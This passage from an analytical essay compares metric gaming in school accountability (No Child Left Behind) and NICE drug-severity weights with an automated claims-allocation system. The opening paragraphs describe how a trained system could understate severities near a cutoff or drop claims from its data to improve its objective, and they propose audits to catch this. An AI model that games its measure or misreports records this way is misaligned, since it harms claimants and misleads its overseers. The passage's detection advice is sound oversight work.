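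The designer can make this harder by keeping the evaluator fixed during training and giving it source records that the system cannot edit. An auditor should then have independent assessors re-examine a random sample, plus extra cases with severities between 0.08 and 0.13, where small errors matter most. If the recorded severities are too low mainly in that range, the incentive is probably the cause, rather than ordinary error. Assessors should also follow up with people the system has removed from its caseload, because omitting a claim from the data lowers the objective by the claim's full contribution.

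Smith and colleagues hoped that an agent would exploit a flawed measure less if it had several objectives and a transform stopped any one of them from dominating, but they left this idea to future work. Their squared penalty for side effects also permits slight breaches, as quadratic penalties generally do, so such a transform does not remove the incentive by itself.

### Evidence from schools and drug appraisal

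The No Child Left Behind Act, introduced in 2002, judged US schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a fixed cutoff, a "proficient" score. Under this measure, a school gained nothing by helping pupils who would fail even with help or pass without it. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes advice to teachers, reported by the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings, to concentrate on the "bubble kids" who could pass with a little extra help. The article also warns that press accounts of this practice relied almost entirely on anecdotes.

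Test scores provide better evidence. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools after the 2002 law and after a similar local reform in 1996. Both reforms noticeably raised reading and math scores among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

Schools also changed which pupils counted. *Below the bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005) describes teachers in Texas who tried to protect their school's rating by referring low-scoring pupils for special education. An allocation system could likewise improve its score by transferring difficult patients to a service its data doesn't cover.

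These results show that people respond to a step, but the school rule was harsher than the objectives discussed here. It counted passes, so a pupil far below the pass mark had no marginal weight, whereas a logistic weight still gives a dying person a marginal weight of 1. The Chicago results are therefore a reason to check for crowding, but they are weak evidence of how strongly a trained system would crowd.

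England's rules for valuing medicines have gentler steps. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose guidance is mandatory for the health service in England and Wales, gives extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. It measures severity by the QALYs that patients lose under current care, both as an absolute number and as a proportion of the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect.

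| Weight on health gains | Proportion of QALYs lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

OHE explains that if the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. A company therefore has two ways to cross each step. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE chose these cutoffs to keep the average weight roughly the same as under its earlier rule for end-of-life treatments. One lung cancer treatment would probably have received extra weight under the old rule but received none under the new one, although the proportion of QALYs lost was only marginally below 0.85.

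The analysis indirectly tests for inflated severity. If companies had learned to push conditions over the steps, the average weight should have risen. It was 1.116 in 464 decisions before the change and 1.125 in 91 afterwards, a difference that is not statistically significant. NICE funded the work and employs several of its authors, who had access to confidential appraisal data.

Manipulation can easily go unnoticed in an average, however. If companies moved a tenth of all decisions from a weight of 1 to 1.2, the average weight would rise by only 0.02. Counting decisions just above and just below 0.85 would be a more sensitive test. NICE also has protections that an automated system might lack. Committees and academic groups examine the evidence closely, and *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out how to calculate the losses.

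The public debate has mostly been about where the steps should be. Industry bodies claimed that NICE was applying the extra weights less often than expected, but Wailoo and colleagues found no shortfall. In OHE's survey, people considered conditions severe from a proportional loss of about 50% and very severe from about 65%. The weight they gave to treating severe conditions levelled off at about 1.7 beyond 65%. If the weight rose in a straight line from 1 at 50% to 1.7 at 65%, each percentage point of loss would add about 0.05. At NICE's steps, one percentage point can add 0.2 or 0.5.

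NICE also monitors the weights in use and plans to investigate if their cumulative average falls below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters. A designer could adopt a similar trigger for an allocation system but would need both an upper and a lower limit, since claimants who exaggerate raise the average and a system that understates severity lowers it. These effects can cancel out, so the designer should also monitor the number of claims on each side of the cutoff.
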